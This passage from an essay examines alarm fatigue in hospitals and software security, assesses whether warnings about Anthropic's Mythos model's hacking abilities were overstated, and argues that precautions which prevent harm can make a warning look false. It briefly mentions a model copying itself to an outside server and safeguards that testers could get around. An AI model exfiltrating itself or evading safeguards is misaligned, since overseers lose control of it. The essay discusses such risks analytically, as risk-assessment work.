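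Severe alarms held up well in Swedish emergency departments too. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, analysed 396,011 alarms from three hospitals over two months. Staff typically confirmed a severe alarm in 11 seconds and a less severe one in 132 seconds. By the study's estimates, an extra 50 alarms an hour would add less than half a second for severe alarms and about ten seconds for the others. (Confirming an alarm isn't the same as treating the patient, and the researchers couldn't tell which alarms were false.)

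If AI staff behave like these nurses, excess warnings will most weaken their response to moderately serious warnings. They will still react to "the model has copied itself to an outside server", but a report of slightly odd behaviour during testing may wait for weeks.

### Too many alerts to handle

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), Ancker, Edwards and colleagues tried to distinguish overload from a gradual loss of response to a familiar alert. They examined the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who had received more than 1.2 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, over three and a half years.

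The evidence favoured overload. For each extra reminder that clinicians received per visit, they were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. Seeing more patients made no difference, so the problem was the number of reminders at each visit rather than the total amount of work. When the clinic introduced six new reminders, clinicians didn't become less likely to accept them over the following months. (An earlier study of alerts about clinical trials did find such a decline, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.)

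A 30% drop in the acceptance rate per extra reminder is large enough that adding reminders can reduce the total number accepted. A clinician who gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them accepts an average of 0.6 per visit. With four reminders, the rate falls to 14% and the average to 0.56. With five, the rate falls to 9.8% and the average to 0.49. This assumes that the extra reminders caused the drop, which a comparison between clinicians can't prove.

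Clinicians also accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats about the same patient. This could be due to overload or to a reasonable belief that a repeated reminder contains nothing new. The two kinds of fatigue are hard to separate in practice because a system that sends too many alerts usually sends many useless ones.

A premortem can create the same problem. If it produces thirty concerns for four engineers to review, it may inflate the estimated total risk and leave them less time for the three concerns that matter. Limiting the list, or ranking it before anyone else sees it, would reduce the engineers' workload without changing any probability estimates.

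### Software flaws found by AI

In software security, AI produces warnings faster than people can act on them. In *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), the security company VulnCheck attributed 1,061 published flaws to AI-assisted discovery and had evidence that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. It put the share at 1.4% for all flaws published in the first half of the year, down from 1.9% a year earlier.

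Most of the other 98.6% are real flaws that no attacker is known to have used, in some cases perhaps because somebody fixed them in time, so they shouldn't be called false alarms. Under the threshold rule, a 1.4% chance of an attack justifies a repair if the attack would cost more than about 70 times as much as the repair. That is easily true of a flaw in a bank's payment system, but probably not of one in a program with only a few users. The 1.4% is the chance that attackers exploit a flaw somewhere, so the risk to any one organisation is usually lower.

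The more urgent problem is overload. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to its Mythos model to secure their software. According to VulnCheck's half-year report, only 126 of these had been added to the public catalogue of flaws. Finding a flaw now takes little effort, but somebody still has to confirm it, write a fix and check that the fix breaks nothing else.

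The number of published flaws has grown sharply, but the number that need urgent attention has hardly changed. VulnCheck found that attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, in line with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. If a team can fix 100 flaws out of 1,000, and 14 of the 1,000 are urgent, it will fix 1.4 urgent ones on average by choosing at random. If the list grows to 2,000 and still contains 14 urgent flaws, the same effort will fix only 0.7. Ignoring the list is also unsafe, because the median time from publication to known exploitation, for flaws that attackers exploited, fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*.

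Telling the team that every flaw could be catastrophic would make this worse by raising the priority of all 2,000 equally. The team needs a ranking that puts the 14 near the top.

### Checking the warning about Mythos

Anthropic's warning about Mythos is one of the few prominent AI warnings that can be compared with later evidence. In April 2026, the company said that Mythos Preview was a leap forward in finding and exploiting software flaws, and that the consequences could be severe if such abilities spread. A month later, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that the early fears were looking exaggerated.

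Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) assessed the two abilities separately. To measure exploitation, it combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had relied on results from an early version of Mythos, or on benchmarks where both models scored close to the maximum, to argue that the two were equally capable. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also describes Mythos Preview as a step up, in a field where progress was already rapid.

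The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. When Mythos examined curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already checked, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's main advantages in finding flaws were probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

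The warning was right about exploitation, but its claim about discovery was unproven, so calling the whole warning "true" or "overhyped" would have hidden the difference. It was also too early in May to judge the consequences, because Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Epoch AI expected that if such abilities became widely available, developers would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

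Critics said a video about Mythos from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours had exaggerated the danger. Wiblin responded in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* and gave even odds that the critics were right. But neither he nor Insurance Journal measured whether anyone took the next AI warning less seriously, and Epoch AI studied the model, not how people reacted to warnings about it. For now, the claim that AI warnings have lost credibility rests on analogies with tornado warnings and hospital monitor alarms, where the evidence for a cry wolf effect is mixed.

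Researchers could study whether software maintainers respond more slowly to AI-written reports after receiving several false ones. Controlling for how many reports were waiting at the time would separate lost trust from overload.

### When a warning prevents the harm

Sceptics also pointed out that no cyber catastrophe had followed the release of models like Mythos. How much this counts against a warning depends on whether people acted on the warning. Suppose a new model has a 50% chance of being dangerous, and a safe model causes no harm. A dangerous model has an 80% chance of causing serious harm within six months if the company releases it without restrictions, but only a 10% chance if the company restricts access and fixes the most exposed software first.

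| What the company did | Chance the model is dangerous, after six months without harm |
|---|---|
| Released it without restrictions | 0.10 / 0.60 = 17% |
| Restricted access and fixed software first | 0.45 / 0.95 = 47% |

Six months without harm are good evidence that a model was safe if it ran without restrictions, but almost no evidence if it ran with them, because a dangerous model would probably have caused no harm under restrictions either. Someone who looks only at the outcome will think the warning was a false alarm, and this will happen more often the better the precautions work.

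The same reasoning can excuse a bad warning, since anyone whose prediction fails can say that the precautions must have worked. Tornado forecasters don't have this problem, because taking shelter doesn't affect whether a tornado touches down. With AI, the precaution often changes the hazard itself, so assessors need evidence that doesn't depend on whether a disaster happened.

Bonafide's definition of an actionable alarm suggests one solution. An alarm that led to treatment counted as actionable even if the patient came to no harm. An AI company could likewise count a warning as justified if the follow-up found a real fault, such as a safeguard that testers could get around.

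If the company's risk register gives one likelihood under current controls and another under the planned response, the company can use the outcome after a precaution to score only the second. To test the first, it would have to give the unrestricted model to a red team on a closed network and see what the model can do.
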